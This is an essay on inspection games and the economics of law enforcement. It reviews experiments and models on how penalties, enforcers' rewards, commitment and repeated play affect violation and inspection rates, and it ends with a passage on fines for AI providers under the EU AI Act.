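Enforcement deterred theft somewhat more when the enforcer kept the fine. The difference was weak, as Baumann and colleagues note. It did not appear in the amounts that offenders took, or when offenders had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible choice by the enforcer. There were also signs that offenders stole more often in the version with rewards when the enforcer did not invest.

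A third version of the game gives clearer evidence. The fine was meant for the charity, but the enforcer could keep it, and the offender knew the enforcer's decision before choosing whether to steal. Of the enforcers who invested in detection, 65% chose to keep the fine. Offenders who faced such an enforcer were 21 to 25 percentage points less likely to steal than offenders whose fine would go to the charity. This comparison includes only 80 offenders.

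Baumann and colleagues suggest that people dislike ending up with less than others. An offender who takes everything and pays the fine ends up with 500 points, while the enforcer ends up with 700 if they keep the fine but only 450 if it goes to charity. The results did not support the opposite hypothesis, that unpaid enforcement should be more effective because an enforcer who pays for detection without any reward signals that stealing is really wrong.

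In an inspection game, a violator's dislike of enriching the inspector works like a higher penalty that only the violator feels. It would lower the equilibrium inspection rate and leave the violation rate at k/(r + a·p). It could reduce violations further only through the own-payoff effect, or where violators can see the inspection rate, as they could in Paris.

The reward had a much larger effect on the enforcers, who were about 30 percentage points more likely to invest in detection when they kept the fine. The increase was greatest among those whose questionnaire answers rated acts such as drunk driving and tax evasion as less wrong. Baumann and colleagues worry that paying enforcers from fines would attract people with fewer scruples. Their experiment excluded one danger of such pay, since enforcers could not fine innocent people. They cite a 2013 experiment by Erte Xiao in which enforcers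 could profit by punishing innocent people, and punishment lost much of its influence on behaviour.

American governments once paid many law enforcement agents by results, but had largely stopped by the late nineteenth century because they feared the rewards distorted enforcement. In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a return to paying enforcers out of the fines. William Landes and Richard Posner replied a year later that private enforcers who kept the fines would enforce too much.

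Baumann and colleagues review field studies suggesting that enforcers respond to revenue. Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann found that American towns issue more traffic tickets when their budgets are tight, and that the extra tickets make the roads safer. Whether a higher fine has the same effect depends on who ends up with the money. Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson studied laws that let police keep property they seize, and found that local governments cut their own payments to the police by the amount collected. Such a department formally has a stake in the penalty, but seizures don't increase its budget, so its a is close to zero and the violation rate returns to k/r.

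## How enforcers and offenders respond to a penalty they can see

For a higher penalty to leave violations unchanged, inspectors have to check less often, and violators have to expect them to. In the Leipzig experiment with penalties of 6 and 25, inspectors did check less, but the rates don't show what people expected of each other. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured both the enforcers' choices and the violators' expectations in a single experiment.

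### Choosing a penalty and a detection rate

The experiment ran online in July and August 2025 with 675 people in groups of three. Each group had 1,500 points, about 9 euros, set aside for the German Red Cross, and one member, the violator, could take them. A second member, the enforcer, chose the chance of catching a theft: 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% or 85%. The cost rose from 75 points for the lowest rate to 750 for the highest, and the enforcer earned nothing from a catch. If the enforcer caught the violator, the 1,500 points went to the Red Cross and the violator also paid a penalty that nobody received.

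The penalty was 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. In one version of the experiment, the third member of the group chose it and paid for it. In another, the enforcer chose both the penalty and the detection rate and split the costs with the third member. In the third version, a computer drew the penalty at random. In all three versions, violators saw the penalty before deciding but never saw the detection rate.

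A violator who takes the money gains 1,500 points if the theft succeeds and loses the penalty otherwise. The theft breaks even when the detection rate equals 1,500 divided by the sum of 1,500 and the penalty:

| Penalty | Cost of setting it | Break-even detection rate | Lowest available rate at which theft loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 94% | none |
| 700 | 225 | 68% | 70% |
| 1,300 | 450 | 54% | 55% |
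| 1,900 | 750 | 44% | 55% |

An enforcer who only wanted to make theft unprofitable could therefore reduce enforcement when the penalty rose from 700 to 1,300, and save 180 points. Becker thought governments wanted this kind of saving.

### Enforcers looked harder when a person had set the penalty

Friehe and colleagues expected a higher penalty to influence the enforcer in two opposing ways. It deters some thefts, so there is less to catch, as in the inspection game. But an enforcer who wants thieves to suffer gets more satisfaction from each catch when the penalty is heavier. Such an enforcer has, in effect, a positive stake in the penalty, unlike the inspector who dislikes harsh penalties.

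Enforcers chose higher detection rates at higher penalties when a person had set the penalty, but not when the computer had drawn it. Many chose the lowest rate regardless of the penalty the computer drew. Enforcement did not fall as the penalty rose in either case.

The link between penalty and detection rate is hard to interpret when the enforcer chose both. Somebody who cares about the Red Cross will pay for a heavy penalty and a high detection rate, so the two go together without one causing the other. The version with separate roles is more informative because the enforcer was reacting to another person's decision. The third member also paid for the penalty when the computer drew it, so the expense alone cannot explain why enforcers followed a person's choice. They may have taken a costly choice as a sign that the matter was serious.

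This evidence comes from few groups because most people chose low penalties, on average 435 points when the roles were separate and 578 when the enforcer held both. Of the 77 groups with separate roles, only ten had a penalty of 1,300 and one a penalty of 1,900. Among these 77 groups, detection was not reliably higher at 700 than at 100, so the whole effect comes from eleven enforcers.

The experiment is also a weak test of the inspection game's prediction that harsher penalties reduce inspections. Tsebelis's police officer stops patrolling when it is no longer worthwhile, but enforcers in this experiment never earned money by checking. An enforcer who cared only about money would choose 25%, the minimum, at every penalty. The groups played a single round, so enforcers could not watch thefts decline and then cut back. Penalties also cost their setters money, whereas a legislature in the inspection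 game can raise the fine for free. Rauhut's inspectors earned points for each catch and played for 30 periods, so his experiment better tests whether inspections fall. The newer experiment shows that people who enforce a rule for reasons other than pay need not check less when penalties rise, and may check more.

### Violators did not connect the penalty with the risk

Before learning the actual penalty, each violator guessed the enforcer's detection rate for all four possible penalties. A correct guess could earn 2,000 points, more than the theft itself.

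The average guess barely changed. From the lowest penalty to the highest, it rose by 2.5 percentage points when the roles were separate, rose by 3 when the enforcer chose both, and fell by 5 when the computer drew the penalty. The differences between the three versions could easily be due to chance.

The flat average hides opposite opinions:

| Expected effect of a higher penalty on detection | Share of violators |
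|---|---|
| More detection | 34% |
| Less detection | 33% |
| No change | 20% |
| No clear pattern | 13% |

Only a third of violators had the expectation that the penalty result requires, and about as many had the opposite one. Violators guessed exactly right in 42% of groups with separate roles, 32% when the enforcer chose both and 28% when the computer drew the penalty. These guesses were somewhat better than picking at random from five rates, which would be right 20% of the time, but they were not good.

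Violators did respond to the penalty itself. The fitted model implies that, with separate roles, 74% of violators who thought detection unlikely would take the money at a penalty of 100, 48% at 700 and 32% at 1,300. The figure at 1,900 is 39%, but 21 of the 25 groups with that penalty were in the computer's version, so the apparent rise means little. At a given penalty, who had set it made no difference to thefts.

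The own-payoff effect appeared here without one of its possible causes. Thefts fell, but not because people inferred from a heavy penalty that somebody must be watching. On average, they treated the chance of detection as fixed, as Tsebelis's pedestrian treats the chance of rain, and responded to the larger loss. In this experiment that was not much of a mistake, since enforcers did not inspect less when the penalty was higher.

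Violators who play repeatedly could learn the detection rate without reasoning about the enforcer. In *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy?*, Friehe, Langenbach and Mungan (2023) had people learn from experience whether their own chance of detection was high or low, and found that the severity of the penalty influenced how they revised their beliefs. Even when people can infer nothing about the detection rate from the penalty in advance, the penalty may therefore affect what they conclude after being caught.

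Drivers seem to learn more from being caught than from the size of the fine. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler followed more than a million cars through speed-camera records. After a ticket, the speeding rate dropped by a third and repeat offences by 70%, while a higher fine had only a limited additional effect. These results concern drivers who had already received a ticket, so they are weaker evidence of how the public responds when a higher fine is announced.

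### Enforcers who fear punishing the innocent

Harsh penalties give an enforcer with unclear evidence another reason to hold back, because a mistake does more harm to an innocent person. Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, measured how much this reluctance reduces deterrence.

In an experiment in Bonn, 144 participants worked in pairs, each with a violator and an enforcer. The violator could take 2,400 points meant for a children's charity. If the violator left the money alone, it still had a 50% chance of disappearing in some rounds and no chance in others. The enforcer saw only whether the money was gone, and could then impose a fine of 1,200 or 3,600 points at no cost. The fine went to the charity, and the enforcer's pay was fixed.

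Suppose that half of all violators take the money and that untouched money disappears half of the time. Of every four violators, two take it and one loses it by accident, so a third of the people under suspicion are innocent. In the model, an enforcer weighs the money left with unpunished thieves against the fines imposed on innocent people, multiplied by a personal aversion α to the second mistake. With a violation rate of x, the enforcer punishes when

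x × 2,400 ≥ (1 − x) × 0.5 × α × p

At x = 50%, everyone with an α of up to 4 punishes when the fine is 1,200, but only those with an α of up to 1.33 punish when it is 3,600.

If all enforcers had the same α, a higher fine would increase violations, which is worse than the penalty result. For example, enforcers with an α of 1 are indifferent at a violation rate of 20% when the fine is 1,200 and 43% when it is 3,600, so tripling the fine would more than double violations in a mixed equilibrium. But enforcers differ, so a higher fine leads some to stop enforcing while others continue.

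To separate the effects, Feess and colleagues asked half of the participants for a complete plan. Violators in that half stated whether they would take the money if none of the 12 enforcers in the room punished, if one did, and so on up to 12. In the other half, enforcers made the same kind of plan for each number of violators. The direct effect of a higher fine is the change in behaviour when the other side's behaviour stays the same. The equilibrium effect also allows for the other side's actual response. With a 50% chance that the money disappears by accident, the results were:

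| | Fine 1,200 | Fine 3,600 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, same number of punishers | 34.4% | 12.1% | −22.3 |
| Violations, actual number of punishers | 34.4% | 27.3% | −7.1 |
| Punishment, same number of violators | 79.4% | 75.8% | −3.6 |
| Punishment, actual number of violators | 79.4% | 48.5% | −30.9 |

About two thirds of the direct deterrent effect disappeared because enforcers punished less. The larger fine by itself made them only slightly more reluctant to punish. Most of the decline in punishment came from the drop in violations, which made missing money weaker evidence of guilt. In the sessions where violators simply decided whether to take the money, the share who took it fell from 78% to 44%, so the chance that a suspect was innocent rose from 13% to 39%. As in the inspection game, enforcement became less attractive because the penalty had reduced violations.

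That drop of 33 points is almost five times the estimate of 7, which casts doubt on the estimate, although Feess and colleagues treat the drop as further support for deterrence. The difference may be partly because violators without a plan had to guess how many enforcers would punish. Violators who made plans also gave their guesses, which fell only from 6.3 of 12 enforcers to 5, while the true number fell from 7 to 3.7. People who underestimate how lenient enforcers will become are easier to deter.

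At the true punishment rates, taking the donation was worth about 650 points more than leaving it when the fine was low and about 1,100 points more when it was high. At the rates violators expected, the advantage fell from 825 points under the low fine to 650 under the high one. Tripling the fine thus made theft more profitable, but violators expected it to become less so. Risk aversion probably contributed too, since a violator who had to pay the high fine ended the round 1,200 points in debt.

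When money could go missing only if someone took it, the size of the fine made no significant difference to punishment. Better evidence also deterred more people than a fine three times as large. Among players in the violator role who decided without a plan, 17% took the money at the low fine when it could not disappear by accident, compared with 44% at the high fine when it could.

*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) works out when a higher fine increases violations. For any given violation rate, doubling the fine halves the highest aversion, α, at which an enforcer still punishes. If more than half of the enforcers who used to punish continue to do so, the expected fine rises and violations fall. If fewer than half continue, the expected fine falls and violations rise. The direction depends only on how enforcers'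 aversions are distributed, not on how violators feel about stealing.

The Aachen experiment, with 192 participants, used fines of 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 points. Averaged over three levels of uncertainty, the share of enforcers who punished was 38%, 37% and 30%, and the share of violators who stole was 61%, 60% and 44%. The middle level of uncertainty, where untouched money disappeared half of the time, came close to the case in which fines backfire. When the fine doubled from 2,400 to 4,800, punishment fell from 45% to 20%, so the expected fine dropped from about 1,090 points to 975. Yet theft fell from 66% to 44%. Punishment hardly changed at the other two levels, so this result may partly be noise, but it fits the Bonn results, which also indicate that violators respond more to the visible fine than to enforcers' leniency, which they cannot see.

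### Inspectors whose employer sees only the catches

Enforcement can also weaken when the evidence is clear. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's model, a government pays an inspector according to the number of detections but cannot see how closely the inspector monitors or how many people offend. Potential offenders know the monitoring rate, and each offends if the gain exceeds the expected fine.

In the simplest example, gains range evenly from 0 to 1. The offence rate is then 1 minus the monitoring rate times the fine:

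| Fine | Monitoring rate | Offence rate | Detections per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 8 |

With a fine of 1, an inspector can deliver 16 detections by monitoring 20% of the time and catching a few of many offenders, or by monitoring 80% of the time and catching most of a few. The government cannot tell these apart and pays the same for both, so the inspector picks the cheaper option, monitoring 20% of the time. No payment scheme based on detections can therefore push monitoring above the rate at which detections peak. Doubling the fine lowers that monitoring rate from 50% to 25%, but the lowest offence rate the government can achieve stays at 50%.

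This result resembles the penalty result, but it does not require the two sides to choose simultaneously. It applies to the government's best pay scheme, not to every scheme. Suppose the inspector's cost grows with the square of the monitoring rate, and the bounty per catch is just large enough to produce 20% monitoring at a fine of 1. If the fine doubles and the bounty stays the same, monitoring falls to 14%, but offences still fall from 80% to 71%. Keeping monitoring at 20% would require tripling the bounty.

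Buechel and Muehlheusser also write that a harsher fine can reduce deterrence if gains follow some other distribution, but their formulas do not seem to support this for the lowest achievable offence rate. Offences depend only on the expected fine, and detections equal the expected fine times the offence rate, divided by the fine. Doubling the fine therefore halves detections at every expected fine, but does not change which expected fine produces the most detections. However, a higher fine reduces offences if the original fine is so low that detections keep rising until monitoring reaches 100%.

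The model fits tax evasion, doping and parking offences better than burglary, because burglary victims report the crime, which gives the government a second measure of crime. An inspector who minds offences enough to accept the extra effort will instead prefer the higher of two monitoring rates that produce the same number of detections. In the example with a fine of 1, this inspector would never choose a rate below 50%.

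## Inspectors who commit to an inspection rate, and play over time

In the experiment with the Red Cross money, violators saw the penalty but had to guess how likely the enforcer was to catch them. An inspector could try to deter people by announcing the inspection rate. For this to work, the inspector has to fix the rate in advance and keep to it after violators respond, and violators have to believe it. This is what commitment means in inspection games, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection to the penalty result assumes that police can commit.

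### What an announced rate is worth

At an inspection rate of y, a violation has an average payoff of g − yp, so a rate just above g/p is enough to make violations unprofitable. To get every driver to obey the limit in the running example, the police must announce a rate slightly above 83% when the fine is 6 and slightly above 20% when it is 25.

Committing to an inspection rate reduces violations only if the inspector loses something when violations occur. With the payoffs used so far, the police earn 10 for each catch and lose nothing when people speed, so at a fine of 6 they would announce a rate slightly below 83%. Everybody would then speed, and each inspection would earn the police 5.

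Suppose every violation lowers the inspector's payoff by 10, whether or not an inspection catches it, perhaps because speeding causes accidents. Without commitment, neither side changes its behavior. The loss is the same whether or not the officer inspects, so an inspection is still worth xr − k more than staying at the station, and the violation rate is still 50%. But the inspector's average payoff drops from 0 to −5 because half of the drivers speed.

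| Inspector's policy | Violation rate (both fines) | Inspector's payoff, p = 6 | Inspector's payoff, p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 50% | −5 | −5 |
| Announces just above g/p | 0% | −4.2 | −1 |
| Announces just below g/p | 100% | −5.8 | −9 |

An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate pays only for the inspections, which cost 0.83 × 5 = 4.2 per encounter at the lower fine and 0.2 × 5 = 1 at the higher one. Raising the fine therefore saves this inspector 3.2 per encounter, but it does not change the payoff of an inspector who cannot commit.

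Even with commitment, the fine does not change the violation rate in this table, because the police achieve full compliance at either fine. But a higher fine lets them achieve it with fewer inspections, which matters when their budget is limited. If they can inspect only 30% of drivers, everyone speeds when the fine is 6, but nobody does once the fine exceeds 5/0.3, or about 16.7.

For the inspector to prefer preventing violations to catching them, the loss from a violation must also exceed r × g/p, which is 8.3 at a fine of 6 and 2 at a fine of 25. An inspector who loses 5 from each violation would therefore let everyone speed under the low fine and stop all speeding under the high one.

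If drivers differ in how much they gain from speeding, the fine affects violations more gradually. Suppose their gains range evenly from 0 to 10 and the inspector again loses 10 from each violation. At a fine of 6, the best rate to announce is 92%, and 45% of drivers still speed. At a fine of 25, a rate of 40% is enough to stop everybody. If the inspector does not commit to a rate, half of these drivers speed at either fine.

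### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once drivers obey the limit, each inspection costs the police 5 and catches no one. Police who announced a rate of 20% could save 1 per encounter by staying at the station, and police who announced 83% could save 4.2. Drivers who expect the police to stay at the station will ignore the announcement, so Tsebelis thought that letting the police move first made no difference.

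The inspector therefore needs something that makes a broken promise impossible or visible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes a "roulette wheel" or similar device that decides whether an inspection takes place, with a probability that the other side can verify. People then need to trust only the device, not the inspector's motives. As Tullock pointed out, a supervisor who sets a patrol quota can also make the commitment credible, but only if the supervisor does not share the officers' wish to save money.

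### Inspector leadership

The idea of an inspector who commits comes from arms control. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied an inspector who may announce a mixed strategy in advance and an opponent who has already promised to comply. The opponent cannot respond with a threat, because doing so would mean admitting openly that the promise is worthless. Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader, and this arrangement "inspector leadership". Avenhaus and colleagues argue in their survey that it applies naturally to inspection games.

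In Maschler's model, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods. The opponent can count the visits and plans a single violation. Von Stengel extends the result to opponents who plan several violations with different rewards. The simplest case has one visit and two periods. Suppose the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if a violation goes undetected. If it is caught, the violator loses b. The inspector still loses 0.5, because even a caught violation means the inspections failed to secure compliance.

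In the second period, the violator knows whether the inspector has used the visit. If so, a violation is safe, and if not, it is certain to be caught. In the first period, a violator who complies therefore gets 1 if the visit happens now and 0 if it does not. A violator who breaks the rule gets −b if the visit happens now and 1 if it does not. The two options are equally good when

y = −by + (1 − y), which gives y = 1/(2 + b).

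| | b = 4 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit in the first period | 17% | 10% |
| Chance of a violation, no commitment | 72% | 70% |
| Chance of a violation, inspector commits | 17% | 10% |
| Inspector's average loss, no commitment | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Inspector's average loss, inspector commits | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The inspector makes an early visit with the same probability with or without commitment. Without commitment, the violator breaks the rule in the first period two thirds of the time, and a harsher penalty does not reduce the inspector's losses. With commitment, the violator complies as long as the inspector still has a visit left, and breaks the rule only if the inspector has used it early. A harsher penalty makes an early visit less necessary, so the inspector is more likely to still have the visit later.

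At these odds the violator is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent violator would choose what suits the inspector. Von Stengel explains that if the violator did anything else, the inspector could raise the announced rate slightly and make compliance strictly better. In both versions the violator earns the same on average, and the whole benefit of commitment goes to the inspector.

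Some safeguards inspectors already tell the inspected party which procedures they will use. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) start from this practice in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* and find that announcing the procedures leads to compliance under reasonable assumptions. Their model also allows for false alarms, which the running example leaves out.

*Commitment versus Flexibility* considers the case where the offender moves first and the enforcer responds. Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed this case because an offender cannot credibly commit to an illegal act. The counter-argument is that some offences are visible and hard to undo, such as a building put up without a permit. In the running example, an inspector who could see a violation before deciding would inspect exactly the drivers who speed, since r exceeds k. Nobody would then speed, and the inspector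 would have no inspection costs, which is better than the −1 the inspector gets by committing at the higher fine. Commitment is valuable because most violations are hidden when the inspector has to choose.

### Inspectors who stay for a long time

Police who patrol the same roads for years may not need a randomizing device to commit to an inspection rate, since the long-run inspector in Andreozzi's model does as well as one who can commit. The running example shows what such an inspector would lose by departing from that rate.

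Suppose that drivers find out each month what the inspection rate was, and that they never again trust police who cut patrols. With a fine of 6, cutting patrols for one month saves the police 4.2 per encounter, because drivers still obey the limit that month. After that, the police get −5 per encounter instead of −4.2, so cutting patrols is worthwhile unless they expect to be patrolling for at least five more months. With a fine of 25, cutting patrols saves only 1 and then costs 4 every month, so the police would keep to the promised rate even if they had only a 20% chance of still patrolling next month.

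With these payoffs, people can believe an announced inspection rate only if the chance of another month is at least g/p. A higher penalty therefore makes the announced rate easier to believe, because the police save less by breaking their promise and lose more afterwards.

The argument depends on drivers noticing when the rate changes, and few could do so from their own experience. A driver who makes ten trips has an 11% chance of meeting no patrol if the inspection rate is 20%, and a 35% chance if it is 10%. For most drivers to notice a change, the police would have to publish reliable figures, or drivers would have to pool what they know.

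The lack of repetition was also an early objection to Tsebelis's model. In *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a single encounter between two players can represent crime and policing. Bianco argued that the game should be iterated, so that players could take the past and the future into account. Tsebelis defended his result in the same exchange, and again with new models in 1993.

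Game theory partly supports each of them. If both sides play the one-shot equilibrium in every round, neither can gain by deviating, so Tsebelis's prediction is still possible in a repeated game. But Bianco is right that other outcomes become possible, including some with far fewer violations. For example, the police could choose not to patrol as long as a driver speeds only every third round. If either side breaks this understanding, both return to the one-shot equilibrium for good.

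A driver who speeds out of turn gains 5 at once but loses the permitted speeding in later rounds. With an 80% chance of another round, drivers will accept being allowed to speed in one round out of three, and with a 95% chance, in one out of 14. Repetition under this kind of understanding lowers the violation rate, but a higher fine does not change it, because the one-shot equilibrium is worth 0 to the driver whatever the fine is.

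### Fixed pairs in the laboratory

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, had the same two people play an inspection game with each other at least 70 times. From round 70 on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The main experiment had 178 participants at the University of Nottingham, half of them employers and half workers. A worker who shirked saved 15 points of effort but lost a wage of 20 if the employer inspected. Inspecting cost the employer 15 points. In each cell, the worker's payoff comes first:

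| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker shirks** | 15, 10 | 35, 5 |
| **Worker works** | 20, 30 | 20, 45 |

The one-shot equilibrium is 75% shirking and 75% inspection. In the 17 pairs who played this basic game, inspectors inspected 70% of the time, but workers shirked only 46% of the time. The shirking rate stayed about the same, while the inspection rate rose and settled at 75% in the last third of the rounds.

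At a shirking rate of 46%, an inspection lowers the employer's earnings in that round by about 6 points on average. Careless choices cannot explain how often the employers inspected, because in a quantal response equilibrium employers inspect more than half of the time only if more than 75% of workers shirk, however precisely the players choose. The employers behaved more like inspectors who maintain a reputation.

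Their earnings support this reading. An employer who could commit to inspecting slightly more than 75% of the time would earn about 34 points per round, compared with 15 in the one-shot equilibrium. The employers in the experiment earned 22.8, a little less than halfway from 15 to 34. The workers earned 20.1, almost exactly the 20 they would get with or without commitment. However, the experiment had no version in which strangers played with the same payoffs, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

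In the other versions, employers learned what the worker had done and could then spend up to 5 points on a sanction or a reward. Each point spent took 3 points from the worker or gave the worker 3. In some versions employers could do this only after an inspection, and in others at any time. Another 72 participants played versions that allowed both sanctions and rewards.

| Employer's extra option | Inspection rate | Shirking rate | Joint earnings per round |
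|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% | 42.9 |
| Sanctions, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% | 47.5 |
| Sanctions, at any time | 55% | 29% | 46.8 |
| Rewards, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% | 48.7 |
| Rewards, at any time | 32% | 15% | 62.5 |
| Both, only after an inspection | 66% | 31% | 47.2 |
| Both, at any time | 20% | 11% | 64.7 |

Sanctions and rewards both mattered, even though a selfish employer would never pay for either in a single round. Sanctions worked mainly as a threat. Workers who knew that sanctions were possible shirked less overall, but those who were caught shirking and given the largest sanction shirked again in the next round about half of the time, as did those whose employer caught them and did nothing.

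The sanctions work like a higher penalty, and the results resemble those in Leipzig, where thefts and inspections both fell. Inspected shirkers lost an average of 6.3 points to sanctions on top of the lost wage, for a total of 26.3. With that loss, a worker does equally well by working or shirking when the inspection rate is 57%, and employers inspected 56% of the time. The match may be luck, since the drop in inspections from 70% was not statistically reliable. The drop in shirking was reliable, and the one-shot equilibrium does not predict it. Nosenzo and colleagues did not vary the automatic penalty, the lost wage, so they did not test the penalty result directly.

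Rewards did much better here than bonuses did in the experiment with changing partners, where an employer had to inspect before giving a bonus. An employer who could give rewards at any time could thank a worker without inspecting, and the worker had reason to earn the next reward. In theory, a 1-in-6 chance of another round is enough to sustain this arrangement. Workers shared in the gains from rewards, whereas the gains from sanctions went entirely to employers.

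### Populations that imitate

Commitment and reputation both require inspectors who plan ahead. The imitators in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model do not plan at all. When they compare themselves with someone in the same role who did better, they switch to that person's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. For very large populations, this gives two equations for how the violation rate x and the inspection rate y change over time:

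dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − yp) / Δ

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(xr − k) / (αΔ)

These are replicator equations, which describe how successful behaviours spread. The last bracket is the advantage of violating over complying in one equation, and of inspecting over not inspecting in the other. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) appear because imitation requires both people to copy and people to copy them. Δ is the largest amount that anyone in either group can gain by switching, and it affects only the speed of change. α is the number of inspectors per citizen, and a small group of inspectors changes its behaviour faster than a large group of citizens.

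These equations produce the cycles around k/r and g/p. Each cycle returns to where it began, and the population does not drift toward the center, so a single disturbance moves it to a different cycle for good.

Suppose that there are equal numbers of drivers and police, and that they start at the equilibrium for a fine of 6, with 50% speeding and 83% inspection. The fine then rises to 25. The violation rate first falls to 0.2%. After inspections become rare, it climbs to 99.8% before they become frequent again. Someone evaluating the new fine could therefore conclude that it nearly eliminated speeding or that it made speeding nearly universal, depending on when in the cycle they measured.

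The violation rate averages exactly 50% over a whole cycle. Dividing the second equation by y(1 − y) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(y/(1 − y)). Because y returns to its starting value over a full cycle, the total change in this logarithm is zero. The average of xr − k must then also be zero, so x averages k/r. The same steps with the first equation give an average inspection rate of g/p.

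The penalty result therefore holds for long-run averages even when nobody calculates an equilibrium. Andreozzi had already found this in 2002 for two groups of equal size. But crime swings around its average, and Ishikawa and Fontanari calculate that, from a given starting point, very high penalties produce the highest peaks, at which almost everybody offends.

### When chance ends the cycle

A violation rate of 0.2% means two speeders among a thousand drivers, and fewer than one among a hundred. In a small town, the last speeder may stop before the violation rate starts rising again, leaving no speeders for others to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated this with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens offending and half the inspectors inspecting. They used k = 1 and r = 4, several gains and penalties, and 100,000 runs for each combination.

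With the gain held fixed, crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high and when it was barely above the gain. Two different mechanisms produce these two safe regions:

| | Very high penalty (g = 5, p = 100) | Light penalty (g = 5, p = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What nearly disappears during the cycle | Offenders | Inspectors who do not inspect |
| Lowest share in the smooth cycle | 0.04% of citizens | About 1 in 70 million inspectors |
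| Likely final state | No crime, no inspections | No crime, everyone inspects |

The figures for the lowest shares come from the formula that Ishikawa and Fontanari derive for the cycles. At the high penalty, 0.04% of 1,000 citizens is less than one person, so offenders disappear. Inspections then earn nothing, and inspectors stop making them. At the light penalty, the idle inspectors disappear first. The rest keep inspecting because there are no idle inspectors left to copy, and citizens stop offending because offending now brings a certain loss, even if a small one. The inspectors are in effect committed to inspecting, though by accident, and they keep paying for checks that find nothing.

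The outcome depends on more than g/p, the ratio of gain to penalty. A small gain combined with a penalty of 10 did not reliably suppress crime, while the same ratio with a much higher penalty did. According to Ishikawa and Fontanari, a high penalty works because it makes inspectors slower to change strategy. With a penalty of 100 and a gain of 5, a caught offender who meets a law-abiding citizen always switches to obeying the law. An inspector who could earn 3 more by inspecting switches only 3 times in 95, because the model divides each payoff difference by the largest one in either group.

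This is a strong assumption, because it implies that raising the fine on citizens makes inspectors slower to react to their own earnings. If each group instead measured gains against its own largest gap, the same kind of cycle would lower the share of offenders only to about 6.6%, or 66 people, and chance would be much less likely to eliminate them. The deterrent effect of very high penalties in this model therefore depends on how fast inspectors adjust relative to citizens, which Ishikawa and Fontanari assume rather than estimate from data.

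Crime was also more likely to die out when there were more inspectors per citizen, and the starting level of crime made little difference unless inspectors were scarce. When inspectors are scarce, they all settle on the same behavior long before citizens do. If crime is rare at the start, inspecting is not worthwhile, so all inspectors soon stop, and crime then spreads because it carries no risk.

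People in the model also never try something that nobody else is doing, unlike the noisy learners in Rauhut and Junker's simulations. Ishikawa and Fontanari's analysis shows that neither crime-free state would last if they did. Where nobody inspects, one citizen who tries speeding gains 5, and others start to copy it. Where everyone inspects, one officer who stays at the station saves the cost of a patrol, and once enough colleagues do the same, speeding becomes worthwhile again.

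## Fines on AI developers and the rate of regulatory inspection

Regulators have begun to threaten AI companies with large fines, including some of the largest under the European Union's 2024 AI Act. If the inspection game describes how that law works, bigger fines would mostly let the regulator check less often. The share of companies breaking the rules would depend on what a check costs the regulator and what the regulator gains by finding a violation. Applying the game to the AI Act is an inference, because researchers have so far modelled AI audits in other settings.

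### The players under the AI Act

The potential violators are companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks to society, have outside experts test the models, monitor them after release, and report serious incidents. The inspector is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only the Commission may enforce these duties, and it delegates the work to its AI Office, according to the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

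| | In the game | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| g | Gain from a violation | Money and time saved by skipping a duty, and any head start on competitors |
| p | Penalty if caught | The fine, or an order to take the model off the market |
| k | Cost of an inspection | Officials' time, model tests, lawyers |
| r | Reward for a catch | A safer model and a reputation for effective enforcement |

### How large the fines are

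The Commission may fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Article 99 sets separate ceilings for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The highest is 7% of turnover or €35 million, for practices that the Act bans (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Since 2 December 2026 these have included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

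The maximum fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days of revenue. A company that gained more than that by releasing a model without the required tests would still profit even if the Commission were certain to catch it and impose the full fine. The maximum is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a company whose turnover triples in a year, it is less than four days of current revenue.

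Harsher penalties leave the violation rate unchanged only where the penalty already exceeds the gain from a violation. If some companies gain more than 3% of turnover from a violation, a higher ceiling on fines would reduce violations even in equilibrium. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, which could cost the provider far more than a 3% fine. But a company will discount both threats if it doubts that the Commission will carry them out.

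### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

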